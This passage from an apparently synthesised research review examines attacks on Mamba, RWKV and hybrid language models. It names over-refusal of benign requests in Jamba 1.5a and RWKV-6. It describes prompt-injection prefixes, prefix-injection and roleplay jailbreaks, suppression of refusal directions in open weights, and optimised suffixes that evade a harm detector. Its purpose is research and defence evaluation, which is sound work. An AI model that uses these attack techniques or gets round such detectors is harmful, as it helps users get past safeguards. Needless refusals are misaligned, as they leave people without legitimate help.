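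The collapse may be an artifact of scoring. The group's appendix attributes Mamba's zero with the end-of-text token alone to the scoring fault. The faulty program dropped special tokens when it converted the output to text, then removed as many characters as the original prompt had contained. Because the special token was already gone, the program would have removed part of the answer too, and could have deleted a one-word answer entirely. Models that read the marker as ordinary text would not have been affected. This would explain why only some models collapsed, but the paper does not say whether the fault affected the results for Jamba and Pythia. Rescoring their answers directly from the generated tokens would show whether it did.

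Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers, scored 0.892 with no trigger and between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the seven standard triggers. It scored 0.958 with the end-of-text token. Only the fake system warning lowered its score, to 0.683. This corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 94.6% to 84.2%, which is larger than the drop any of the seven triggers caused in Mamba-2.8B.

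This result is hard to explain as a weakness simply inherited from Mamba. The trigger that hurt Nemotron had no significant effect on Mamba and made pure Mamba-2 more accurate. Nemotron also has almost twice as many attention layers for each Mamba layer as Jamba, which should have protected it better. Post-training may be the cause, since a model trained to obey system messages might well treat a fake one as real.

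### The prompt-injection test

The group also tested whether these triggers make prompt injection more effective. They used three tasks from Open-Prompt-Injections, a 2024 benchmark by Yupei Liu and colleagues: judging sentiment, detecting spam and recognising duplicate sentences. The attacker hides a different task in the data, and the score measures how well the model performs that task instead of the user's.

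The injected task can stand alone or follow a prefix. The prefix can be escape characters such as line breaks, an instruction to ignore what came before, a fake completion of the user's task, or all three. These are the average success scores.

| Prefix | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
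| Instruction to ignore | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Fake completion | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| Combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

With the combined prefix, success rose by 25.3 points on Jamba and 10.7 on the smaller Llama, but fell by 10.7 on the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues see this as a sign that hidden state poisoning amplifies prompt injection in hybrids.

The other results in the table make that interpretation hard to defend. The fake completion multiplied the success rate by 1.455 on Jamba and by 1.463 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has no recurrent state to poison. The rate rose by 22.3 percentage points on Jamba and 12.6 on the Llama, but Jamba started much higher. On the smaller Llama, the fake completion slightly reduced the success rate.

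The two Llama models have nearly the same architecture, yet their responses to the combined prefix differ by 21.4 points. Jamba and the smaller Llama differ by 14.6. Size and training can therefore produce a gap at least as large as the one the group attributes to the Mamba layers. Results also varied a lot across tasks, with standard deviations of up to 0.18, and the comparison includes only one hybrid.

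After reading similar triggers in RoBench-25, Jamba still answered almost every question about the earlier text, which raises a further doubt. If the prefixes had erased the user's instructions from its memory, they should have erased some of the abstracts too. It seems more likely that Jamba retains the user's task and does the attacker's anyway. Whatever the cause, Jamba is still the most vulnerable of the three models in this test, which matters to anyone choosing between them.

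### Signs of the attack inside the model

To see where the damage occurs, Le Mercier and colleagues measured the size of each Mamba block's output at the token just after the trigger. In blocks 28 to 37, larger outputs correlated with lower benchmark scores, most strongly in block 29, where the correlation was −0.97. The researchers suggest that the trigger first fills the early hidden state and then disturbs the middle blocks, where other research has located much of Mamba's factual recall.

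The scoring fault undermines this finding. The correlation rests on only eight points, the seven triggers and the prompt without one, and the fake system warning is wrongly scored as zero. That trigger strongly influenced the result because it produced the largest output in block 29, 12.06 compared with 9.49 for no trigger. With its accuracy corrected and scores averaged over the four versions of the prompt, the correlation is only about −0.2. Leaving that trigger out gives about −0.8, from seven points. There may be a real link among the fake replies, but an alarm based on block 29 would respond most strongly to a trigger that barely harmed the model.

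*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) instead tries to detect the attack from the decay factors. It measures the largest factor in Ā_t, which belongs to the slowest-fading number in the state. If that factor is small, everything in the state is fading quickly. A gradient-based attack on Mamba-130M, a much smaller model, reportedly lowered the average factor from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy on a recall task from 72.3% to 19.8%.

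This outside follow-up used its own attack rather than replicating the original study. Its numbers warrant caution because it also reports that the 130-million-parameter model solved 61.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which is implausible for a base model of that size. On Mamba-2.8B, the model in the original study, a cruder attack with shuffled words gave an average factor of 0.8778, compared with 0.8787 for normal text, a difference far too small to explain a loss of memory. A test on the transformer GPT-2 was inconclusive because the prompt templates revealed which texts were attacks.

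Bonetto also applied triggers made for Mamba-130M to the hybrid Zamba2. The average factor fell from 0.294 to 0.256, so the triggers appeared to affect the recurrent layers. But the experiment measured only the decay, and the attention layers could have kept whatever the recurrent layers lost. Nobody seems to have independently repeated the RoBench-25 experiments themselves.

### CLASP, a detector for these triggers

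*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes a detector that runs a document through Mamba-2.8B before the main model reads it. A separate classifier, made of many small decision trees, then uses the activity of Mamba's blocks to label each token as harmful or harmless. It takes up to 409 measurements per token, including 13 components of the block outputs that behave differently on triggers. The main model can have any architecture, because the detector doesn't use its internal activity.

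The group tested CLASP on 2,483 résumés, since applicants have a reason to manipulate automated screening systems. They made three copies of each résumé: one clean, one with one or two of 15 harmful triggers, and one with harmless twins of those triggers in the same places. The twins are a good control because without them the classifier could learn just to spot inserted text.

CLASP detected attacked résumés with an F1 score of 99.3%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged documents that contain an attack, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector finds. When the researchers left one trigger at a time out of training, the average F1 was 96.9%. When they left out a whole group of five similar triggers, the average was 91.6%, but F1 was only 82.2% for the group made up of special tokens and language about safety or deleted memory.

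CLASP would probably perform worse on new attacks, because the group chose the decision threshold that gave the best F1 on each test set, which a defender can't do for an attack nobody has seen. They also did not test attackers who know about CLASP and try to evade it, triggers in other languages, or documents other than résumés.

A more basic problem is that CLASP's labels don't always match the harm. It labels all 15 triggers as memory attacks, but two of them, the fake system warning and the plain instruction to ignore what came before, had no significant effect on Mamba in the corrected results. One of the matched texts it labels harmless is the fake reply that lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points. CLASP clearly detects a certain kind of suspicious text, which may be useful, but its accuracy is not evidence that it detects a corrupted hidden state.

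False alarms would also matter more in real use than in the test, where a third of the documents contained an attack. If 100 out of 10,000 résumés contained one, CLASP would find 99 of them and wrongly flag about 40 honest applicants, at its error rates for familiar triggers. At its rates for the hardest unfamiliar group, it would find 83 and wrongly flag about 900. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every flagged document, partly because the most common false alarms involve semicolons, dashes and the word "I", which some applicants may use more than others.

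## Jailbreaks and refusal in Mamba, RWKV and hybrid chat models

A jailbreak can succeed without making the model forget anything, unlike text that erases a model's hidden state. The widest comparison of jailbreaks across architectures is *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026). Bosco and Srinivasan attacked the attention-free Falcon-Mamba-7B, the recurrent RWKV-6, the hybrid Zamba2-7B and several transformers, using the same types of jailbreak and the same automated judge. The attacks' success rates don't indicate that recurrence makes a model easier or harder to jailbreak. They also conclude that all these models share one internal representation of refusal, but their experiments only partly support this.

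### Success rates before any defence

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a set opening. In roleplay, the attacker asks it to answer as a character without rules, and in fictional framing, the attacker presents the request as part of a story. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

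| Model | Type | Plain request | Prefix injection | Roleplay | Fictional framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | state-space | 10.5 | 98.0 | 81.5 | 87.0 |
| Mistral-7B | transformer | 26.5 | 98.0 | 63.5 | 96.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | 2.5 | 25.0 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| RWKV-6 (7B) | recurrent | 3.0 | 47.5 | 19.0 | – |
| Zamba2-7B | hybrid | 8.9 | 31.7 | 0.0 | – |

The two transformers differ by 73 points under prefix injection, and no two models in the table differ by more. Post-training is the likely reason. Bosco and Srinivasan describe Llama as the more heavily safety-tuned of the two, and Mistral answers more than a quarter of harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Falcon-Mamba's 98.0% therefore provides little evidence about the effect of state-space layers, since a transformer with weak safety training does just as badly.

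Models of the same type differ almost as much. Prefix injection succeeded 98.3% of the time on the hybrid Zamba2-2.7B, compared with 31.7% on the 7-billion-parameter version. Falcon3-Mamba-7B, a second pure Mamba model trained separately, answered 13.0% of roleplay requests and 56.0% of fictional ones, far fewer than Falcon-Mamba.

The prefix-injection rates come from 200 prompts for Falcon-Mamba, 100 for each transformer, 40 for RWKV-6 and, according to the paper's main table, 100 for Zamba2. But Zamba2's reported rate of 31.7% isn't possible with 100 prompts, and both the rate and its published margin of error match 19 successes out of 60. With so few prompts, the order of the three models with the lowest rates is uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 17.5% to 34.3% for Llama, from 21.3% to 44.2% for Zamba2 and from 32.9% to 62.5% for RWKV-6.

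RWKV-6 also refused 32% of a set of harmless prompts worded to sound harmful, compared with 12% for Falcon-Mamba and 3% for Zamba2. Some of its resistance may therefore come from refusing more often in general rather than from identifying harmful requests accurately.

The judge was Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model trained to flag unsafe text. The choice of judge affects the scores. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe a type of attack that scores 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% under a stricter judge. The effect is smaller for Falcon-Mamba, whose prefix-injection rate was 78.0% under ShieldGemma-9B, a second judge from another model family.

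### From steering vectors to a refusal direction

Bosco and Srinivasan mainly ask where refusal happens inside these models. Their approach derives from Paulo and colleagues, who in 2024 applied a steering method from transformers to Mamba and RWKV. The method computes the difference between a model's average activations when it gives each of two opposite answers, then adds that difference to the activations while the model runs. Paulo and colleagues tried it on seven behaviours, including refusal.

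Steering had little or no effect on refusal in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba or in a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data. At 7 billion parameters, it affected refusal less in RWKV-5 than in Llama-2's chat version. But the test scored multiple-choice answers rather than actual refusals, and the researchers had tuned Mamba and RWKV on ordinary conversations, so these models may have learned little refusal behavior for steering to change.

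Bosco and Srinivasan found the same problem in Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for programming that rarely refuses anything. A simple classifier could perfectly separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations, but no steering that left the text coherent made the model refuse. A model can therefore represent that a request is harmful without having learned to refuse it.

The newer study also builds on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a transformer's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find this refusal direction, researchers average the activations on harmful prompts, subtract the average on harmless ones, and scale the result to length one:

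u = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Adding a multiple of u to a layer's output should make the model refuse more, and suppressing u should make it refuse less. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) steer Mamba models to raise their scores on ordinary benchmarks rather than to affect safety.

### Rotating the direction into another model

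Two models store information along different axes, so the refusal direction of one means nothing in the other until someone works out how the axes correspond. Bosco and Srinivasan gave the same harmful and harmless prompts, typically 250 of them, to a transformer and a target model. They put the paired activations in two matrices, X_s for the source and X_t for the target, and looked for the rotation R that brings the first as close as possible to the second:

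minimise ‖R X_s − X_t‖ subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I means R preserves all lengths and angles, and may include a reflection. Multiplying the transformer's refusal direction by R gives a candidate direction in the target.

The two researchers prefer a rotation because, they argue, a more flexible map could produce the target's refusal direction from unrelated data and a rotation could not. This argument is too strong, since a rotation can turn any single direction to match any other. If both models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones at all, that difference is probably a large part of what their activations have in common on these prompts, and the best-fitting rotation will align it. The mapped direction was indeed nearly identical to the target's own, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 in Falcon-Mamba and 1.00 in RWKV-6.

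As a control, they fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs of prompts, and a harm detector transferred from the transformer then did worse than chance. But random mismatching pairs many harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the control would fail even if the rotation used only the two labels. Shuffling prompts only within the harmful and harmless groups would show whether the models share anything finer than the distinction between harmful and harmless.

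A test with few labels gives better evidence that a direction for detecting harmful requests can transfer from Llama to Falcon-Mamba. The test used 64 labelled prompts, none of them from the category of harm to be detected. A direction calculated in Falcon-Mamba from those prompts alone caught 62.8% of the harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A direction carried over from Llama, using the same 64 prompts to fit a flexible map, caught 74.2%. Some of what Llama had learned about other kinds of harm therefore transferred, which would help anyone building safety tools for a new architecture with little data.

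### Suppressing the direction

A separate, more convincing experiment tested whether the direction controls refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan suppressed the mapped direction while each model answered plain harmful requests. As a control, they mapped a random direction through the same rotation, made it perpendicular to the target's refusal direction, and suppressed that instead. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model answered harmfully.

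| Model and layer output | Source of the direction | No change | Refusal direction suppressed | Random direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, Mamba | Llama | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba, Mamba | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6, recurrent | Llama | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba | Llama | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention | Llama | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

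The evidence is strongest for Falcon-Mamba, where directions mapped from two different transformers had the same effect, the random direction had none, and the answers stayed coherent. When the model's own direction was suppressed, 41.5% of requests got a harmful answer, close to the rate with the mapped directions. Suppressing each transformer's own direction gave 50.5% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral, so refusal in Falcon-Mamba seems to depend on one direction about as much as it does in a transformer. In all three models, around half of the requests or more still failed to get a harmful answer, so refusal doesn't depend only on that direction.

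Zamba2 shows the largest effect at its Mamba layers, although the strength of the intervention needed careful tuning. At the strength that worked best for adding the refusal direction, suppressing it made the text incoherent, and the random direction scored 85.0%. The researchers then chose the highest of several strengths at which at least 80% of answers stayed coherent. At a lower strength, where every answer was coherent, the rates were 60.0% for the refusal direction and 5.0% for the random one, so the effect doesn't depend on incoherent text.

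Bosco and Srinivasan infer that Zamba2's refusals depend mainly on its Mamba layers rather than its attention layers. The comparison isn't fair, because they tuned the strength of suppression only for the Mamba layers. For the attention layers, they reused the strength chosen for adding the direction, which had already proved wrong in the Mamba layers. The confidence intervals for the 16.7% and 8.9% at the attention layers also overlap.

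RWKV-6 is the hardest case to interpret. Suppressing a random direction raised the rate from 3.0% to 32.3%, which suggests either that almost any disturbance weakens this model's refusals or that the judge misclassified answers. A check by two human raters suggests the judge was wrong. They found harmful help in only one of 17 answers with the random direction suppressed, and in 17 of 28 with the refusal direction suppressed. If the judge overcounted this much, RWKV-6's 47.5% under prefix injection may also be too high.

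Whether or not the representation is shared, anyone with the weights of an open model can suppress its refusal direction, and a recurrent architecture doesn't prevent this.

### Measuring the direction at a layer's fresh output

Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. If a layer receives x and outputs F(x), the next layer receives x + F(x). Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that researchers must estimate the refusal direction from F(x) rather than from x + F(x), and that it doesn't matter where they then add the direction.

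In a test under prefix injection with additions of equal size, a direction estimated from fresh outputs lowered attack success on Falcon-Mamba to 6.0% wherever it was added. With a direction estimated from the residual stream, attack success was 100%, largely because the text became incoherent and the judge counted it as compliance. On Mistral, attack success was 15.0% when the fresh-output direction was added to the fresh output and 23.0% when it was added to the residual stream, compared with 48.0% for the residual direction.

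The two Falcon-Mamba results are necessarily identical, because adding a vector to F(x) changes x + F(x) by exactly that vector. In RWKV-6, the direction from the recurrent output lowered attack success when added there, but had no effect when added to the residual stream. Even with a residual direction four times as large as the residual activations, attack success stayed at 47.5% and the text remained coherent. The next layer should then have received little besides the added vector, so this result is surprising enough that a fault in the test needs to be ruled out.

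"Must" is also too strong, because the residual direction can work too. On Llama, adding a small amount of it cut attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text coherent. On Zamba2, a small addition cut attack success from 36.7% to 1.7%, but one 50% larger raised it to 88.3%, with the text still coherent. The direction from the fresh output seems easier to use safely.

Other experiments on Falcon-Mamba suggest that refusal doesn't depend much on the recurrence itself. A classifier using the model's step size Δ ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 95% of the time, compared with 79% for B and 78% for C. Yet fixing Δ at its average value hardly changed the model's behaviour. It refused in 23 of 24 answers, compared with 22 when Δ varied normally. The test was small, but it is evidence against the idea that selection decides what the model refuses.

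The researchers also added the refusal direction only to the part of the layer's output that carries the current token forward without passing through the recurrence. This lowered attack success from 100% to 17.5% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 13.3% to 43.3%. In transformers, adding the direction to the part of each layer that processes each token separately worked as well as adding it to attention, or nearly as well. These results don't suggest that refusal in recurrent models needs a separate explanation.

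### A defence that only matches a fixed refusal

Bosco and Srinivasan used the refusal direction to build a defence. A detector uses the model's activations on the prompt to estimate the probability that the request is harmful. If the estimate exceeds one half, the defence adds the refusal direction throughout the answer. Under prefix injection, attack success fell as follows.

| Model | Without defence | With defence |
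|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 98.0 | 5.0 |
| Mistral | 98.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| RWKV-6 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 31.7 | 5.0 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 31.7 | 0.0 |

For RWKV-6, successes fell from 19 to 11 out of 40, which could be chance. Roleplay was harder to stop. The defence lowered roleplay's success rate on Falcon-Mamba from 81.5% to 30.0%, partly because the model would begin with a disclaimer and then comply anyway. On Mistral, the defence raised the rate from 63.5% to 78.0%.

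Returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired was much simpler and worked equally well. On Falcon-Mamba, both defences cut attack success to 0% in a test scored by keywords. On a hard set of harmless prompts, the refusal rate was 46.3% with steering, 47.5% with the fixed refusal and 32.5% with no defence. Bosco and Srinivasan accept that steering adds no protection over the fixed refusal, and present it as a test of what the direction does.

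In practice the fixed refusal is better, because the steering fails in longer answers. The main results come from answers of at most 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, prefix injection succeeded 17.5% of the time against the defended Falcon-Mamba, and only 10.5% of the answers were coherent. No steering strength tested gave both safe and readable text at that length.

The protection therefore comes from the detector, which can misclassify prompts that use jailbreak wording. Detectors trained only on plain prompts flagged every harmless request wrapped in jailbreak wording, on the two transformers and Zamba2. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data fixed this everywhere except at Zamba2's Mamba layers. RWKV-6's detector instead missed every harmful request in a roleplay wrapper, though it caught all the same requests in plain form.

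This casts doubt on a finding about Mamba in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026). Kadali and Papalexakis trained classifiers on the activations of eight models, including Mamba-2.8B, and could reliably tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones in all eight. But Mamba-2.8B is a base model, so it had no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. The classifier may have recognised only the unusual wording of jailbreaks, as Bosco and Srinivasan's first detectors did.

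Kadali and Papalexakis also blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks by skipping the layers where the signal was strongest, counting garbled answers as blocked. They tested this only on a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose safety training had been removed. Their abstract lists "Mamba2", but they used the first version of Mamba. For state-space models, the study shows that the two kinds of prompt look different inside the network, but it doesn't show whether jailbreaks work.

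### Optimised suffixes

An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, usually meaningless, that an automated search adds to the end of a request to make the model comply. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same gradient-guided search on several models, with a 20-token suffix and 500 steps per request. It succeeded 41.0% of the time on Mistral, 22.0% on Falcon-Mamba, 6.7% on the transformer Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0% on Llama. Falcon-Mamba's rate again falls within the range of the transformers. The defence lowered the rates to 18.0% on Mistral and 6.0% on Falcon-Mamba.

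The gradient search's 22.0% success rate against Falcon-Mamba may understate the model's vulnerability. In another test, a search without gradients found a suffix that succeeded 97.5% of the time. If both searches started from plain requests, the gradient search was far from the strongest attack available, as ordinary PGD was against the largest VMamba models. Gradients that pass through a long recurrence may guide the search poorly, so testing with gradient attacks alone could make a recurrent language model look safer than it is.

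The researchers then ran the gradient search on Falcon-Mamba with the steering switched on, so that the suffix could adapt to it. The detector fired on all 100 resulting prompts, and attack success was 1.0%, compared with 15.0% for the same prompts without the defence. This is limited evidence that the defence withstands adaptive attacks, because the adapted suffixes were weaker than the ordinary ones even against the undefended model, and the search targeted the steering rather than the detector, which provides the protection.

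When the attack targeted Falcon-Mamba's detector, a suffix optimised to look harmless stopped the detector from firing on any prompt, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. The detector had averaged its evidence over all the tokens, so harmless-looking ones at the end could outweigh the request. A new version, which gives most weight to the most suspicious tokens, fired on every attacked prompt, even after a search that targeted it directly.

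The improved detector has an advantage against suffix attacks regardless of architecture, because these language models process text from left to right and a suffix cannot change the activations of the words before it. Text placed before the request can change those activations, through the hidden state in a recurrent model and through attention in a transformer. A prefix attack optimised against the new detector would be a harder test.

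On Mistral, suffixes adapted to the steering also weakened the detector's response. Attack success against the defended model, measured with ShieldGemma, rose from 5.0% to 12.0%. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the detector in the Mamba model is more robust. They may be right, but they compared only one model of each type, and the search had been less successful against Falcon-Mamba from the start.

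### The evidence on RWKV

Bosco and Srinivasan appear to have published the only jailbreak study of an RWKV model, even though the architecture has attracted interest. *A Survey of RWKV* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes uses from machine translation to time-series prediction, and *The Evolution of RWKV* (Datta, 2024) lists "Robustness and Reliability" among the remaining challenges.

The existing evidence covers one version of RWKV-6 with 7 billion parameters. Steering at the recurrent output seemed to have no effect until the researchers used the conversation format the model was trained on. With that format, adding the refusal direction at one strength lowered prefix-injection success from 47.5% to 17.5%, while adding a random direction of the same size raised it to 82.5%. The text was coherent in both cases. The refusal direction clearly matters in this model, but a disturbance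 unrelated to refusal can also change how often the attack succeeds.

Testing a second safety-trained RWKV model would show whether this fragility comes from the architecture or from one model's training. Paulo and colleagues changed Mamba's and RWKV-5's multiple-choice answers by adding a steering vector directly to the hidden state, though combining this with ordinary steering gained little. Repeating this experiment on real refusals would test whether the decision to refuse depends on what the recurrent state has stored, which experiments on layer outputs cannot settle. RWKV-7 needs its own tests because it can remove individual items from its state and may therefore react differently to the same attack.

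## Safety tests of Jamba and other released hybrid models

The most informative safety test of a released hybrid compared AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.5 Mini with a retrained copy of itself. In 2025 a contractor trained the model further on examples of refusals, without changing its architecture. Harmful outputs fell from 61.7% to 14.4% on the contractor's own tests. AI21's other tests are harder to interpret, and NVIDIA's safety sheet for Nemotron 3 Nano gives no scores.

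### The Jamba 1.5 release

AI21 released Jamba 1.5 in August 2024 in two sizes, Mini with 12 billion active parameters and Large with 94 billion. Both keep the first Jamba's ratio of attention to Mamba layers. *Jamba-1.5* describes post-training that consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. AI21's team knew that training on preferences between answers can improve alignment, but considered careful synthetic data and filtering more important.

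The paper's safety section contains principles but no results. AI21 wrote 60 rules for its models' behaviour and grouped them under the OECD's AI principles. The paper's only safety scores come from two standard benchmarks. RealToxicity measures how toxic a model's continuations of given texts are, and Mini averaged 8.1, compared with 8.2 for the transformer Gemma-2 9B. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Mini scored 54.1, ahead of Llama-3.1-8B at 51.5 and Gemma at 50.2.

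The hybrid performs much like a transformer of its size on these two benchmarks. But neither tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, so a model could do well on both and still give polite, accurate instructions for a crime.

### Sixty thousand attack prompts

AI21 also hired Haize Labs, which automates red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures). Haize Labs announced the work in December 2024, and the scores appear in AI21 Labs' *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI*. The testers wrote 1,000 attack prompts for each of the 60 rules. A second language model then rated each response from 1 (clear compliance with the rule) to 10 (an extreme violation).

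Mini averaged 5.449 and Large 5.906, both within AI21's limit of 6. AI21 then summarised the rules in a system prompt, instructions that the model reads before every request. The averages fell to 5.070 for Mini and 5.062 for Large, just above the stricter target of 5. The system prompt removed almost all of the difference between the two models without changing their weights.

These averages are hard to translate into a level of safety. An average of 5 could mean that every response was a borderline case, or that half scored 1 and half scored 9. AI21's own example of a 5, which few people would call harmful, is an answer in which the model agreed that it processes data faster than people do, then listed its limitations. The rules also cover much more than dangerous requests, including political divisiveness and any suggestion that the model has feelings. The sample judging prompt gives the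 judge the response and the rule but not the user's request, which makes a partial refusal hard to assess.

AI21 used the test responses to train the next round of models. *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, an AI21 developer's post on the OECD's website, describes repeating this cycle until no response scored above 5. That can't be true of the models with published averages above 5, because some of their responses must have scored above 5. The post also calls Haize Labs independent, but AI21 describes its work with Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI as "paid consulting engagements" in the *AI21 Transparency Report*, in which Stanford's research centre CRFM grades the company's answers about its own practices.

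AI21 reported no transformer's score on these prompts, so the results are no evidence about hybrids as a class.

### How Enkrypt AI trained Jamba 1.5a

Enkrypt AI sells safety testing and safety training for language models. *Jamba 1.5a* (Boettcher, 2025) describes how the company attacked Jamba 1.5 Mini, looked for the areas where it failed most, and generated synthetic training data aimed at them. Enkrypt added the resulting 690 Jamba-specific prompts to a general set of more than 50,000.

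Each example has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. In the examples that Boettcher prints, the accepted response is a one-line stock refusal and the rejected one complies with the prompt. One prompt presents a harmful request as part of a study and includes an instruction to begin the answer with set words, so the training data included at least some prefix-injection jailbreaks.

The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). For each example, the standard version minimises

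−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the accepted response and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability of a response under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training responds to a change. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

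The formula uses only the probabilities of whole responses, so it works the same way whether a model computes them with attention, recurrence or both. Enkrypt could have used the same data on a transformer.

### Results for Jamba 1.5a

Enkrypt ran all the evaluations. The table gives the scores in percent, and lower is better. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

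| Model | Harmful outputs | Bias | CBRN | Toxicity | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.67 | 87.86 | 14.00 | 13.64 | 78.67 |
| Jamba 1.5a | 14.44 | 81.65 | 10.33 | 2.73 | 49.78 |
| Mistral Small | 60.56 | 85.79 | 11.83 | 5.45 | 79.11 |
| Aya 23 8B | 58.89 | 90.44 | 9.17 | 13.36 | 80.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.44 | 86.30 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 24.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.78 | 87.08 | 7.33 | 0.55 | 46.67 |

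Harmful outputs fell by a factor of 4.3 and toxic ones by a factor of 5. The other improvements were smaller. The CBRN score fell by about a quarter, and only Mistral Small and the original Jamba scored higher in the table. The bias score barely changed.

All six rates of harmful output correspond to whole numbers out of 180, so there were probably 180 prompts. In that case Jamba's harmful outputs fell from 111 to 26, a drop far too large to be chance. Claude 3 Haiku's lead over Jamba 1.5a would be three prompts, too few to show a real difference between the two models.

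Boettcher, AI21's chief AI policy officer, writes that Jamba 1.5a beats GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku for safe use in business. The claim rests on Enkrypt's leaderboard, which ranked Jamba 1.5a 11th and Claude 3 Haiku 21st among more than 125 models. But Claude 3 Haiku did better on four of the five tests, and a plain average of the five scores would put it slightly ahead, at 30.9 to Jamba's 31.8 (lower is better). The order therefore depends on how Enkrypt combines its tests.

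The training had little effect on Jamba's general ability. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 44.67 to 44.86, and its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 demanding user requests, fell from 43.4 to 42.9. The new model was more cautious, fully or partly refusing 10.2% of the Arena Hard requests, compared with 3% before. For example, it refused to give the steps for making hydrochloric acid, which the original model had explained.

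If Jamba 1.5a had refused another 7% of prompts at random, its rate of harmful outputs would have fallen only to about 57%, so broader caution explains only a little of the improvement. Most of it must come from refusals aimed at the kinds of prompt in the test.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that the new model would do as well elsewhere. Enkrypt AI found the weaknesses, supplied the training and measured the improvement. Its *Advancing AI Safety* (2025) uses the results to advertise the same service to other customers. The company's *Advancing safety & alignment for the Jamba model family* reports that the training took four cycles. After each one, Enkrypt attacked the model again with its adversarial tests and extended the training data to cover the failures it found. A model trained this way may improve much more on those tests than on new attacks.

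Outsiders can't easily repeat the evaluation because, according to Stanford CRFM, the two companies had not released the necessary prompts and code. Enkrypt did publish the 690 Jamba-specific training prompts, so a researcher could at least test Jamba 1.5a on attacks that clearly differ from them.

### Same architecture, a fourfold difference

These doubts limit what the result shows about Jamba 1.5a's safety, but they matter much less for the question of architecture. Jamba 1.5 Mini and Jamba 1.5a have the same layers in the same order, so architecture cannot explain any of the 47-point difference between them. Even if the improvement holds only for attacks that resemble the training data, it shows that post-training alone can change a rate of this kind about fourfold.

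How hybrids compare with transformers on this test depends on which version of Jamba is used. The original was almost level with two transformers, Mistral Small and Aya 23, while the retrained version produced about a quarter as many harmful outputs as either. The original had already been through AI21's own post-training, and its average in the red-teaming by Haize Labs was within the company's limit.

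Architecture could still have some effect. Enkrypt did not report giving the same training to a transformer. A transformer's rate might have fallen to 5%, or only to 30%. The results for Jamba alone can't show whether the same data works consistently better on one architecture.

AI21 has disclosed less about later versions. It told Stanford that Jamba 1.6 went through the same process but cited only the results for Jamba 1.5, and Stanford gave it no credit for showing that its safety measures work. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary statement to the OECD, AI21 Labs lists the benchmarks it uses and says it hires outside testers, but again gives no results.

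### NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models

Nemotron 3 Nano is a hybrid with 30 billion parameters. It combines Mamba-2 and attention layers with 23 mixture-of-experts layers, which process each token separately. The benchmark table in NVIDIA's model card compares Nano with the transformers Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, programming, long documents and other abilities. The table includes no tests of plain harmful requests or jailbreaks.

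NVIDIA's separate safety sheet for *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists two datasets the company used to evaluate content safety, a public one and an internal one about minority sexuality. The sheet gives no scores and doesn't mention jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses harmful requests. Le Mercier and colleagues tested Nano independently, but for memory loss rather than refusal.

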